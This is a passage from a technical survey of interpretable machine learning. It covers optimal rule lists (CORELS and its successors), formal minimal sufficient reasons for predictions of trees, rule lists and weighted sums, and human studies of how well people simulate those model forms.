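Goel and colleagues proposed a points score for such decisions in 2016. They reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to one with 98, kept the three variables with the largest weights, and rounded those weights. An officer adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge, and 1 for sights and sounds of criminal activity, and searches if the total reaches a cut-off.

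The rounded score has few useful cut-offs. With a cut-off of 2 or more, it found less than a quarter of the weapons. With a cut-off of 1, it found about as many as the best CORELS list but selected more than 30% of stops. Every CORELS list found at least 40% of the weapons on average while selecting well under 25% of stops, and one found more than half.

One of those lists had just two rules:

```
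if suspicious object, predict yes
else if stop in transit authority location, predict yes
else predict no
```

This is the same as giving one point for each condition and searching when the total is 1 or more, so the result is not evidence that lists suit this problem better than scores. The comparison mostly shows that picking the largest weights and rounding them is a poor way to build a score, as the rounding experiments with RiskSLIM also showed. The lists could also use location, which the three-variable score could not, although some of the CORELS lists did not use it.

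The records cover only people officers chose to search, so the results may not hold for other stops. Goel and colleagues also wanted to reduce racial disparities, which this comparison does not measure.

On a smaller set of 29,595 searches from 2014, logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found the most weapons but also flagged the most unarmed people. CORELS found an intermediate share of the weapons and raised relatively few false alarms.

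### Where the search becomes too slow

Lowering the penalty on each rule also made the search work grow quickly on the 2014 police data, even though the pool had only 46 antecedents, each with a single condition.

| $\lambda$ | Rules in the optimal list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
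| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

A lower $\lambda$ penalizes length less, so the search also has to rule out longer lists. At the lowest setting, it examined prefixes of up to 17 rules.

The number of training cases is a smaller problem than the number of possible prefixes. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives the worst-case running time as the number of prefixes multiplied by the number of cases. Doubling the cases doubles the work for each prefix, while the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the list. Angelino and colleagues designed CORELS for roughly 1,000 antecedents and lists of up to ten rules. They expect difficulty when many relevant features are highly correlated, because it is then hard to exclude large regions of the search space.

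Users can stop CORELS after a set number of prefixes. It then returns the best list found so far and an upper limit on how much of the search remains, but no certificate of optimality. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes this as how CORELS handles datasets with many features. Stopping early is often harmless. In the police data, for example, the search found the optimal list long before it could prove the list was optimal. But a "CORELS list" reported in a paper may not have a certificate.

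The choice of antecedent pool can matter more than the search. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025) ran CORELS on several datasets with two pools for each, one from FP-Growth and a much smaller one from a neural network. On one dataset, switching to the smaller pool (335 antecedents instead of 23,271) raised accuracy from 90% to 99% and made CORELS about thirty times faster. On another (1,409 instead of 275,003), it raised accuracy from 85% to 87% and made CORELS about 240 times faster.

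These gains would be odd if both searches had finished, because adding antecedents to a pool can never worsen the best training objective. A larger pool should then do worse only through overfitting. It seems more likely that CORELS stopped early on the larger pools and returned poor lists.

### Later methods for learning rule lists

Several groups have changed what CORELS optimises. The software package FairCORELS, by Aïvodji and colleagues, supports six statistical measures of fairness and can produce a set of lists with different trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. A fairness limit complicates the proof of optimality because the permutation bound is no longer safe by itself. The bound keeps the more accurate of two orderings, which may lead only to lists that break the limit, and discards the other, which could have led to a permitted list.

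The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2021 method that uses SAT and MaxSAT solvers, which solve logical formulas. It penalises the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. CORELS gives "if male" and "if male and age 18–20" the same penalty, even though the second rule has an extra condition. Counting conditions arguably better measures how much a person has to read.

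Others have tried to handle more data. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, run CORELS on a random sample and prove how far the result can be from the best list for the full data. If the best possible objective is $R^*$, their method, SamRuLe, returns with high probability a list whose objective is at most

$$R^* + \varepsilon \max(R^*, \theta),$$

where the user chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$. The required sample size depends on these two numbers, the allowed length of the list and its rules, and the logarithm of the number of features, but not on the size of the dataset. SamRuLe was up to a hundred times faster than CORELS.

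The speed-up from sampling depends on the size of the dataset. On the census income data, Pellegrina and Vandin allowed four single-condition rules over 175 features. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.025$, which they used to compare SamRuLe with heuristic methods, their formula requires a sample of about 32,500 cases. The original dataset has 32,561, so sampling would barely reduce the data. They had made the dataset larger by copying every row 100 times. Sampling does help with datasets such as their two with 5 million and 11 million distinct rows.

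The guarantee is also loose. The best objective on the census data was 0.176, so these settings only ensure a value below 0.264. SamRuLe did much better in the runs compared with the exact solution, finding either the optimal list or one with an objective of at most 0.178. Scalable Bayesian rule lists had an objective of 0.238 every time and left out capital gains, a key feature of the optimal list. This measure puts the Bayesian method at a disadvantage, though, because it aims for good probabilities.

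Lists, like trees, can also pass difficult cases to a black box, as Angelino and colleagues suggested for CORELS. Frost and colleagues reported in 2024 that such lists did better than trees used in the same way. Schwartz and colleagues point out that they compared each method at only one setting. When Schwartz and colleagues compared lists and trees that covered the same share of cases, across the whole range of shares, the lists no longer had an advantage.

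The newest methods avoid fixed cut-offs and pre-mined rules, two of the main restrictions on a CORELS certificate, but they give up the certificate, so users cannot know how far their list is from the best one. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) introduced NeuRules, which learns the cut-offs, the combinations of conditions and the order of the rules together. It uses gradient descent, the small-step method that trains neural networks. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, so NeuRules starts with a soft version of the ordering and hardens it during training into a strict list. Xu and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed both combinatorial and neural methods on a wide range of datasets.

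*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) questions whether better search will bring large gains, citing earlier work on optimal trees in which greedy methods were often optimal or close to it. For rule lists the evidence is mixed. Greedy learners matched CORELS on the re-arrest data, but in Pellegrina and Vandin's tests RIPPER had the worst objective value on every dataset where it finished.

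## What counts as the reason for a single prediction

A certificate of optimality concerns a whole list, but a person who gets a "no" usually wants the reason for that one prediction. To make the first section's idea of a sufficient reason exact, let $\kappa$ be the model and $v$ the case. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason if

$$x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \qquad \text{for every possible case } x.$$

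Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, call a sufficient reason minimal if removing any feature from it would mean it no longer guarantees the prediction. A minimal reason need not be the shortest one. Suppose a model predicts yes when "A or (B and C)" is true, and a case has all three features. Then A alone is a minimal reason, and so are B and C together, because neither B nor C is enough by itself.

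The definition depends only on the model's predictions, so a rule list, a decision tree and a weighted sum that give the same prediction for every input have the same minimal reasons. The model's form affects only how easily someone can find them.

### The re-arrest rule

Under the re-arrest rule, a 30-year-old with one prior gets a no. Having one prior is the only minimal reason, because one prior gives a no at any age, while a 30-year-old with five priors gets a yes. A 30-year-old with three priors also gets a no, but the reason must include both age and priors, because a 22-year-old with three priors and a 30-year-old with five both get a yes.

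| Person | Prediction | Minimal reason | Tree path | Line of the list | Points (cut-off 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22, five priors | yes | priors | priors over 3 | first rule | 3 |
| Age 22, three priors | yes | age and priors | priors not over 3, age under 25, priors 2 or 3 | second rule | 2 |
| Age 30, three priors | no | age and priors | priors not over 3, age not under 25 | default rule | 1 |
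| Age 30, one prior | no | priors | priors not over 3, age not under 25 | default rule | 0 |

The two 30-year-olds reach the same leaf of the tree and the same line of the list, although their minimal reasons differ. For the person with one prior, the tree path includes an unnecessary condition on age. The list's default rule has no conditions, so the reader has to work out the reason from the two rules that did not apply. The points are the most helpful here because the total is 0 and age can add only one point, which is not enough to change the outcome.

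We can leave out age only because we know that the person has exactly one prior. The path's condition is looser, "priors not over 3", which also covers people with two or three priors, and age matters for them. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prefer reasons that use the path's own conditions, because these apply to everyone at the leaf. They treat these reasons as matching one to one with reasons that use the person's exact values. That is correct for yes/no features, but not here, because the tree splits on priors again further down.

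### Cutting priors into yes/no features

CORELS and GOSDT need yes/no columns, and the choice of columns changes the reasons. Suppose the table has "priors over 1", "priors over 3" and "age under 25". The 30-year-old with one prior has a no in all three columns. If every combination of answers counts as possible, there are two minimal reasons for the prediction:

- priors not over 3, and priors not over 1
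- priors not over 3, and age not under 25

Age now appears in a minimal reason, which it did not when priors was a single number. The other reason is also flawed, because it includes "not over 3", which is redundant for anyone with at most one prior. The definition still requires this condition because it also covers impossible people who have more than three priors but not more than one.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) deals with this by adding background knowledge, such as "anyone with over 3 priors has over 1". With that constraint, "priors not over 1" is a sufficient reason by itself. Constraints do not always help. If the columns are "priors over 3" and "priors 2 or 3", both must still be "no" to show that age is irrelevant.

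### Weighted sums: keep the largest margins

For a weighted sum, the shortest reason is easy to compute. When the model predicts yes, the surplus is the amount by which the total exceeds the cut-off. A feature's margin is how far the total would fall if that feature took its least favourable value. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the margins of all the other features add up to less than the surplus.

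The algorithm sorts the features by margin and keeps the largest until changes to the rest can no longer use up the surplus. This takes little more computation than the sort itself. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that the result is the shortest possible reason. Each feature adds one to the reason's length, so replacing a kept feature with one that has a larger margin never makes the reason worse.

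Their example predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the person likes each of four stations. One listener's total is 2.56 above the cut-off for "young". Each answer's margin is the most that changing it could lower the total, and the four margins are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0. Leaving the last two answers open could lower the total by at most 2.49, so the first two are enough to guarantee the prediction. The answer with a margin of 0 already counts against the prediction, so changing it could only raise the total. The shortest reason never includes such evidence, so a reader who wants to see it has to look at the weights.

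The same method can be applied to the earlier logistic model of re-arrest, which gave a 22-year-old with five priors and a job a 47.5% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, the prediction is no. The person's age and priors already raise the total as far as they can, so the job alone is a sufficient reason, and the model never predicts re-arrest for anyone with a job. A reader could easily miss this because the weight for the job (−0.9) is smaller in magnitude than the weight for priors (1.1).

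The job is enough to guarantee the "no" but not the 47.5% probability. Changing any feature with a non-zero weight changes the total, so the reason for an exact probability includes every such feature. Numerical features also need limits on their values. If a model adds a fixed amount for each prior and the number of priors has no maximum, every reason for a "no" has to include the number of priors, because enough priors would turn even a very low total into a "yes".

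### Tree paths with needless conditions

Izza and colleagues prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason, even in the smallest possible tree. In their example, the tree predicts yes if at least one of $m$ features is present. Whichever feature it tests first, it predicts yes if that feature is present and otherwise tests the remaining features in the same way. One path therefore finds only the last feature present and has $m$ conditions, although that feature alone is enough for a yes.

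A program can shorten any path quickly. It goes through the features on the path one at a time, letting each take any value, and searches the tree for a leaf with a different prediction that the case could now reach. If there is no such leaf, the feature is unnecessary and stays free. Otherwise the program restores the feature's original value. Each search visits a node at most once, so the total time grows with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features on the path.

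In the earlier tree for "(A and B) or (C and D)", a case with A, C and D but not B follows the path "A, not B, C, D". The program can free both A and B, because every branch consistent with C and D ends in a yes. Freeing C or D would allow a path to a no-leaf, so the reason is "C, D". A reason found this way has no needless features, but it may not be the shortest one, which is NP-hard to find in a tree.

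Needless conditions are common in practice. In the published optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one. An optimal tree for tic-tac-toe has a path that tests five squares when two of them are enough to determine the prediction. The percentages count each path equally, regardless of how many cases follow it, and only one combination of answers leads down that tic-tac-toe path.

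*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) instead averages the share of unnecessary conditions in a path over cases. For trees from the commercial package Interpretable AI, this average was about 60% on the worst datasets, while on many datasets at least some cases had no unnecessary conditions. The paper also describes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which one path contains 19 questions, at least ten of them unnecessary. A doctor who reads all 19 as the reason for the diagnosis may pay attention to the wrong symptoms.

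### Lines that depend on the lines above

A line in a rule list often has the opposite fault, because its own conditions may not be enough to determine the prediction. The sixth line of the stroke list from Letham and colleagues gives a risk of 4.6% for "age 70 or under". Read by itself, it would apply to a 65-year-old who has already had a stroke, but the list gives that patient a risk of at least 47.8%. The 4.6% applies only to patients who match none of the first five lines.

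The full reason for the prediction for a 65-year-old on the sixth line has six parts: the patient's age and the absence of paralysis, cerebrovascular disorder, transient ischaemic attack, carotid artery disease and altered consciousness. For a 55-year-old on the same line it has only four, because the lines about paralysis and altered consciousness apply only to patients over 60.

Earlier lines matter only if they have a different outcome. In the list "if A, yes; else if B, yes; else no", B is a sufficient reason for a yes, since a case with A would get a yes anyway. Later lines can matter too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a list that begins, with the features renamed, like this:

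```
if A and C, predict yes
else if B and D and E, predict no
else if C and not A, predict yes
else if D and E, predict no
```

The second line applies to a case that has B, D and E but neither A nor C. However, "B, D, E" is not a sufficient reason for the prediction, because adding A and C would trigger the first line. The shortest reason is "not C, D, E". The absence of C rules out both yes lines, and D and E then guarantee a no from either the second line or the fourth. This reason leaves out B, which is in the rule that applied, and needs the absence of C, which that rule does not mention.

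Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest a method that always gives a sufficient reason. The reader takes the conditions of the rule that applied and adds, for each earlier rule with a different outcome, one condition that the case does not meet. They tested this on rule lists from CN2, an older greedy rule learner. On the worst datasets, about half of the conditions in these reasons were unnecessary on average.

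### Why reasons for lists are hard to find

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no fast method can find a minimal reason for every list unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty comes from the fact that a short-looking list can hide a logic puzzle. Take the formula "(A or B) and (C or not A)" and write one rule for each way of breaking it:

```
if not A and not B, predict no
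else if A and not C, predict no
else predict yes
```

A case reaches the default rule, which predicts yes, only if it satisfies the whole formula. Any case that breaks the formula gets a no. If no case can satisfy the formula, the list always predicts no, so the minimal reason for that no is empty. Otherwise, the minimal reason contains at least one feature. A fast method for finding minimal reasons could therefore be used to tell quickly whether a formula of this kind has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the best-known NP-complete problem. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's proof is slightly different and uses a related problem about formulas.

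Trees avoid the difficulty of finding a minimal reason because a program can follow every path and see which leaves a case could reach. In a list, it is hard to detect whether earlier rules together catch every case that a later rule could apply to. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that finding a minimal reason is also hard for decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules.

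### What would change the prediction

People often ask what would have to be different for them to get another outcome. The formal answer is a smallest set of features whose values, if changed while everything else stays the same, can change the prediction. For the 30-year-old with three priors, changing either feature is enough, since a fourth prior or an age under 25 gives a yes. If the same person had one prior, only a change in the number of priors could change the prediction.

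Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each set of changes that flips the prediction. Otherwise, the prediction could flip while every feature in the reason stayed the same. In the "A or (B and C)" example, a case with all three features changes from yes to no if A and B are removed, or if A and C are removed. The minimal sets that overlap with both changes are A alone and B with C, and these are the two minimal sufficient reasons.

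In a weighted sum, changing the features with the largest margins first, until the total crosses the cut-off, alters the prediction with the fewest changes. In a tree, each leaf with a different prediction gives one candidate, the set of features that must change for the case to reach it. Discarding every candidate that contains another gives all the minimal sets of changes, and there are at most as many of these as there are leaves. For rule lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change could alter the prediction is NP-complete, because the case must meet the conditions of a later rule and also fail every rule before it.

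| Form | Any minimal reason | The shortest reason | Whether the prediction can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | fast | fast | fast |
| Tree | fast | NP-hard | fast |
| Rule list | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-complete |

The definition treats every feature as equally changeable. A 30-year-old cannot become 24 and should not try to acquire a fourth prior, so neither change is useful advice, but both show how close the person is to a prediction of yes.

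### How long reasons are in practice

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) compared explanation length on 71 datasets in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*. For a list, they counted the conditions in the rule that applied and in every rule before it, plus one for the outcome. Explanations averaged 2.1 for their own sparse lists, learned with a SAT-based solver, and 2.3 for CORELS. Sparse decision sets averaged 3.4, although a reader of a decision set can usually ignore the rules that did not apply.

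These lengths include every earlier condition, whether or not it matters, so they are not the lengths of minimal reasons. The averages also cover only the datasets that each method finished. The explanations were short mainly because the lists were tiny. Yu and colleagues' sparse lists averaged 2.4 items in total, and a single one-condition rule with a default already counts as three, so more than half of the lists can have had no more than one rule.

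The result reversed when Yu and colleagues required models to fit the training data perfectly. The lists were still much smaller than the decision sets, with 9.1 items against 23.3, but their average explanation was longer, at 7.0 against 3.3. Because the rules in a list are ordered, explaining a prediction also means showing that the earlier rules don't apply, and a longer list can have more of them.

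Ignatiev and Marques-Silva measured true minimal reasons in 360 lists that CN2 learned from 72 datasets. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules. The average reason in a list had between 1 and 15.8 features, and the average set of changes had at most 2.8. Most cases had only one minimal reason.

Siala and colleagues studied decision sets and trees from widely used software, and left out lists because they are very hard to explain. In decision sets from the Orange package, about half of all pairs of rules with different outcomes could apply to the same case, compared with 99% in those from Boomer. The overlap in Boomer is deliberate, because it adds up the votes of many rules, so a single rule is rarely the reason for a prediction.

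They also turned each tree path into a rule and looked for needless conditions. Some are needless because they follow from other conditions in the same rule, as "priors over 1" follows from "priors over 3". More often, a condition is needless because removing it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same outcome already cover. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that they finished analysing had conditions of this second kind, which made up a third of a tree's conditions on average. Optimised trees seem to have less of this problem. Among Interpretable AI's, 135 of 177 had such conditions, and the average share was 10%.

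Siala and colleagues prove that if rules with different outcomes never overlap and no condition is redundant, the rule that applies to a case is itself a minimal reason for the prediction, so readers can copy it directly from the model.

### Whether logical minimality matters

The hardness result for lists matters little for the short lists that people use as interpretable baselines. A list with three rules of two conditions each mentions at most six features, so a program can check all 64 combinations instantly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left CORELS and similar methods out of their experiments because the lists had only a couple of rules. Their program also worked on long lists, finding every minimal reason for every case in all 360 CN2 lists within half an hour per list.

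The hardness result matters more for people working unaided than for computers, but even for people it isn't the main concern. A computer can easily handle a seven-line stroke list, but a reader can still mistake "age 70 or under" for the whole reason for a low risk.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models need separate explanations. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Rudin and colleagues add that such models already show which variables they use and how. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that readers can seldom find a correct and concise reason for a prediction by inspecting the model, so even interpretable models need software to explain them.

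A tree path with a needless age condition is a faithful record of the calculation, because the tree did test age, but it doesn't show that age made a difference to the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's results count against inferring that age mattered, but not against the claim that the path is faithful. They also assume that shorter reasons are easier to understand, but did not test this with readers.

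Another objection is that a sufficient reason has to hold in every possible case, while people may be satisfied with one that usually holds. For the 30-year-old with three priors, a sufficient reason needs both features. But in the twelve-person example, the tree predicts no for six of the eight people with three priors or fewer, so "only three priors" is a fair rough explanation, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee. How often it holds depends on which people are typical, whereas a minimal reason depends only on the model and the possible values of its features.

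Sufficient reasons are also one-sided, because a rule can show where a prediction holds without showing where it stops holding, as Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. They work with neural networks and search for regions that are both sufficient and necessary for an outcome. In the re-arrest rule, "priors over 3" is sufficient for a yes but not necessary, because people under 25 with two or three priors also get one. The condition that is both sufficient and necessary is the entire rule, which takes only two lines to write down because the model is so small.

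## Whether people can follow and use each form

The re-arrest rule is short enough to serve as its own explanation, but Lipton argues that people cannot follow a model of any form once it is large enough. His test is whether a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

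If Lipton is right, nobody can say which form people follow best without specifying the size of each model and the task. Most experimenters have used one of two tasks. In forward simulation, participants work out the model's prediction for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how a change to the case would affect the prediction, or look for a change that would reverse it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who may want to check a client's risk score and argue about how much a small difference in the facts would have changed it.

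### Tables, trees and lists

An early comparison came from Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. According to Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, the participants were 51 non-experts doing forward simulation. They used decision trees, if-then rules, "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, and decision tables. As a decision table, the re-arrest rule looks like this:

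| | 0 or 1 prior | 2 or 3 priors | Over 3 priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | no | yes | yes |
| 25 or over | no | no | yes |

Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. Reading a table only requires finding the right row and column. But a full table doubles in size with every extra yes/no feature, reaching 1,024 cells with ten features, so the advantage probably holds only for small models.

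Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared a decision tree with a Bayesian rule list, both built to imitate a random forest that predicts diabetes. The tree came from their own algorithm and had 31 nodes (15 splits and 16 leaves). The list came from Yang and colleagues' program and was much shorter. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each model, skipping any they could not answer in a minute or two.

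The students did as well or better with the tree, despite its size, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The gap was clear on a question about rule order, which required seeing that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Misreading the "age 70 or under" line of the stroke list is a similar mistake, because in both cases the reader loses track of which patients each line still applies to. Bastani and colleagues add that a list makes it hard to see how one feature works across the model. Age appeared in the first and sixth rules of their list, so a reader had to account for the four rules in between.

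These students could all program, and the list looked like a program, so the format should have suited them. However, Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions and answer options to each model, so the two sets may not have been equally hard. In a second test, on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, they compared a 15-node tree with a decision set and found no significant difference.

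Decision sets avoid the problem with order because each rule can be read on its own. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) tested this with users. According to *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people in that study described the boundaries between predictions faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' counts for long models, where lists needed longer explanations than decision sets, but not with their counts for very short models.

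Researchers who develop rule-based methods often test their own. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) introduces MARS, a method whose conditions can each accept several values of a feature, and reports that people answered more accurately and quickly with it than with competing rule-based models. MARS models were also smaller and used fewer features, so the study does not separate the effects of format and size.

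### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues varied the size and layout of a single form, the decision set. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants had no prior beliefs about the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. They worked out a recommendation, checked a proposed one, or judged whether changing one feature would change whether a recommendation was correct.

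The decision sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome. In other versions, Lage and colleagues repeated the features of the case up to five times across the rules, or added up to five intermediate concepts. For the re-arrest rule, an intermediate concept might be "group X", defined as people under 25 with two or three priors. The rules could then use the name "group X" or repeat its definition each time.

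New concepts added the most difficulty, followed by extra length and then repeated terms, in all three tasks and both settings. The compound columns from the first section, such as "A and B", are new concepts of this kind, and a penalty on the number of rules or leaves does not account for the difficulty they add for readers.

Slack and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, with 900 participants, in which greater complexity slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, similarly found that some rule layouts made readers much faster, with minimal effect on accuracy. An experiment that measures only accuracy can therefore miss much of the effort it takes to read a model. Because layout affects reading speed, some differences between forms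 may come from how the researchers drew them.

### Trees, weights and small neural networks

Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people with at least a high school education to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. They analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had tried properly and who passed an addition check. Each model was trained on artificial data with two, three or five unnamed features. Participants first worked out the prediction for one case, then gave the prediction for a slightly changed case, with their earlier working in view but no blanks for new calculations.

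| Model | Original case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half the answers right in each of the first two columns. Trees did significantly better than logistic regression on both tasks. Logistic regression did significantly better than the neural network only on the changed case, where the network's 54% is indistinguishable from guessing. On the original case, a compact neural network with a good worksheet was about as easy to run as a logistic regression, as Lipton's argument would suggest.

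The logistic worksheet was harder than it had to be. In one example, participants multiplied numbers such as −218 by weights such as 0.2 and −0.09, added the results, and then typed a formula into a search engine to get a probability. The last step was unnecessary, because a total above 0 means a probability above 50%. A scoring system with whole-number points and yes/no features would have removed the multiplication as well. The experiment is good evidence that trees are easier than unrounded weights, but it does not show whether they are easier than a score like 2HELPS2B.

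Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of steps a computer takes to run a model on a case predicts how well people do. Each question in a tree takes three steps: reading the feature, comparing it with the cut-off and checking whether the path has reached a leaf. With two more steps at the end, a path of five questions takes 17 steps and a path of ten takes 32. The count leaves out any part of the model that isn't used for that prediction.

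Participants took longer on models with more steps, whether the model was a decision tree, a logistic regression or a neural network. Their accuracy clearly fell as the number of steps rose only for trees, perhaps because the step counts for the other two models covered a narrow range. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 steps, and some spent over half an hour on one model. Slack and colleagues cannot tell whether the number of steps or the type of model caused those failures, because no tree or logistic regression was that large.

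### The dispute over rules and weights

The question of whether people reason better with rules or weighted evidence is older than machine learning. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) traces it to research on human judgement, in which simple sums of cues often outperformed informal rules, even when every cue had the same weight. Other researchers found that short, explicit rules could rival regression when time or information was limited.

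More recent experiments compare explanations of a black box's individual predictions. LIME fits a small weighted sum to the black box's behaviour around one case. Anchor, from the same research group, looks for a rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. Anchor's developers reported that it made people more precise and reduced their effort in some forward tasks.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that LIME's sparse linear explanations improved people's predictions of a model's output more than Anchor's if-then rules did. They trained 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and tested them on a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The students first studied examples with the network's predictions and tried to predict its output for new people. They then studied the same examples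 with explanations and tried again. They were right 71% of the time before seeing the explanations. LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, and Anchor raised it by 5, which was not significant.

The six-point lead of weights over rules could easily be chance, because the margin of error was about nine points for each method. On film reviews, neither method helped noticeably. Hase and Bansal designed the forward test so that students could not look back at the explained examples, so it tested what they had learned and remembered, not how well they could read an explanation in front of them.

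Students' ratings of the explanations in Hase and Bansal's study did not predict which ones helped in the counterfactual tests. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only opinion. For example, *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a study in which participants evaluated a breast-cancer radiotherapy model's output as raw rules, as a list of weighted factors or as a radar chart. Participants may not prefer the format they use most accurately, although those in Huysmans and colleagues' study did.

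### Trees and weights for wine and mushrooms

Rawshan and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of trees with weights. They trained a small neural network on each of two public datasets, one about wine quality and one about whether mushrooms are edible, using six features in each. They then fitted two kinds of surrogate to each network, trees with a depth of two or three and linear models with three or six non-zero weights. Of the 340 participants, one group saw trees, one saw weights and one saw a random choice of the two on each trial.

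Participants predicted the network's output 40 times, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory, and saw the network's answer after each prediction. They then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature. Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that both kinds of surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so differences in fidelity could not explain differences in how well people predicted the network.

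On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, the tree group was right 78.7% of the time and the weights group 65.6%. The maximum for someone who follows the surrogate perfectly is 90%, because the surrogate itself is wrong about the network in one case in ten. If a person follows it correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise gives the opposite answer, the expected score is

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

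On that assumption, participants applied the tree correctly about 86% of the time and the weights about 70% of the time.

When the tree group worked from memory, its accuracy fell to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. The weights group did about as well with the weights hidden as with them in view. Its accuracy from memory on wine was 72.3%, significantly higher than the tree group's.

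Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to remember than to read, while people absorb weights more easily. That is plausible for the wine task, but on the mushroom task the weights may not have helped much even when people could see them. The study had no group that never saw an explanation, and participants could have learned a good deal from seeing the network's answers. The tree may therefore have contributed little to the 63.9% they scored from memory.

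The data mattered as much as the form of the model. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear than those in the wine data, and that the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves. A rule like "(A and B) or (C and D)" is an extreme case of nonlinearity, because no weighted sum can express it. Increasing the tree depth from two to three, or the number of weights from three to six, had no significant effect, but even the larger models were small.

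### Changing a prediction

Participants found it harder to change the network's output than to predict it. On wine, the weights group succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and the tree group in 26.8%. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Someone who guesses a yes/no prediction is right half the time, but a random change to a random feature may rarely reverse the output, so part of the drop comes from the task itself.

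The score also depended on the network's output, not the surrogate's. Suppose the tree's cut-off for alcohol is 11 but the network's output changes only at 11.5. A participant who raises alcohol from 10.8 to 11.1 has read the tree correctly but still fails. Rawshan and colleagues found that the tree group made smaller changes than the weights group, probably because the tree shows exact cut-offs. Their analysis suggests that the surrogates' boundaries differed substantially from the network's, and that larger changes succeeded more often. The low score for trees on wine may therefore partly reflect low fidelity near the cut-offs, despite the 90% overall agreement.

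### How people reasoned

Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while using both kinds of explanation, and identified seven strategies, three for predicting the output and four for changing it.

People given weights made predictions in two ways. Some multiplied and added roughly, skipping features that contributed little. Others ignored the size of the weights and noted only which answer each feature pushed towards and whether its value in that case looked high or low. People given trees followed the path from the root.

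To change the output, some students with weights calculated how far to move a feature. One had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for the mushroom's height, so reducing the height by a little over 3 would bring the total to zero. Others moved the feature that seemed most influential until the change felt large enough. Students with trees moved one feature across a cut-off, usually the feature at the root or the one in the last question on the path. With both forms, some students repeated a change they had already made on an earlier case.

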